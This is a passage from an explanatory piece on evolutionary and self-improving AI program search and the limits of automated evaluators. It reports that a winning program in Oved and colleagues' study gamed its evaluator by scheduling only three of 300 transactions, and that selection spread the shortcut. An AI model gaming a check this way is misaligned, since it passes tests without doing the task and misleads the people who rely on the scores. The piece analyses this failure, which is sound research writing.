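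Programs can also score well on these evaluators without doing the task. One of Oved and colleagues' tasks was to schedule 300 database transactions efficiently. The winning program scored five times as high as the baseline by scheduling only three of them, and the evaluator accepted it. Selection then spread this shortcut, and in the worst run the 69 best programs all used it. When the researchers counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, evolution's fivefold advantage fell to 2 per cent.

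Noisy scores cause a different problem, because the top candidate may just have been lucky. Suppose 100 agents each have a 50 per cent chance of answering each of 90 questions correctly. The best of them will typically score about 63 per cent, though it is no better than the others. Gideoni and colleagues found this effect when they searched for better ways to organise a language model's work on competition mathematics. The winning designs did worse on new problems than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

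The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids part of the difficulty because its agents improve themselves by writing code, so a coding test measures something close to the ability they need. Nobody has a comparable test for general intelligence. The full coding test was also expensive, so the researchers first gave each agent only ten problems.
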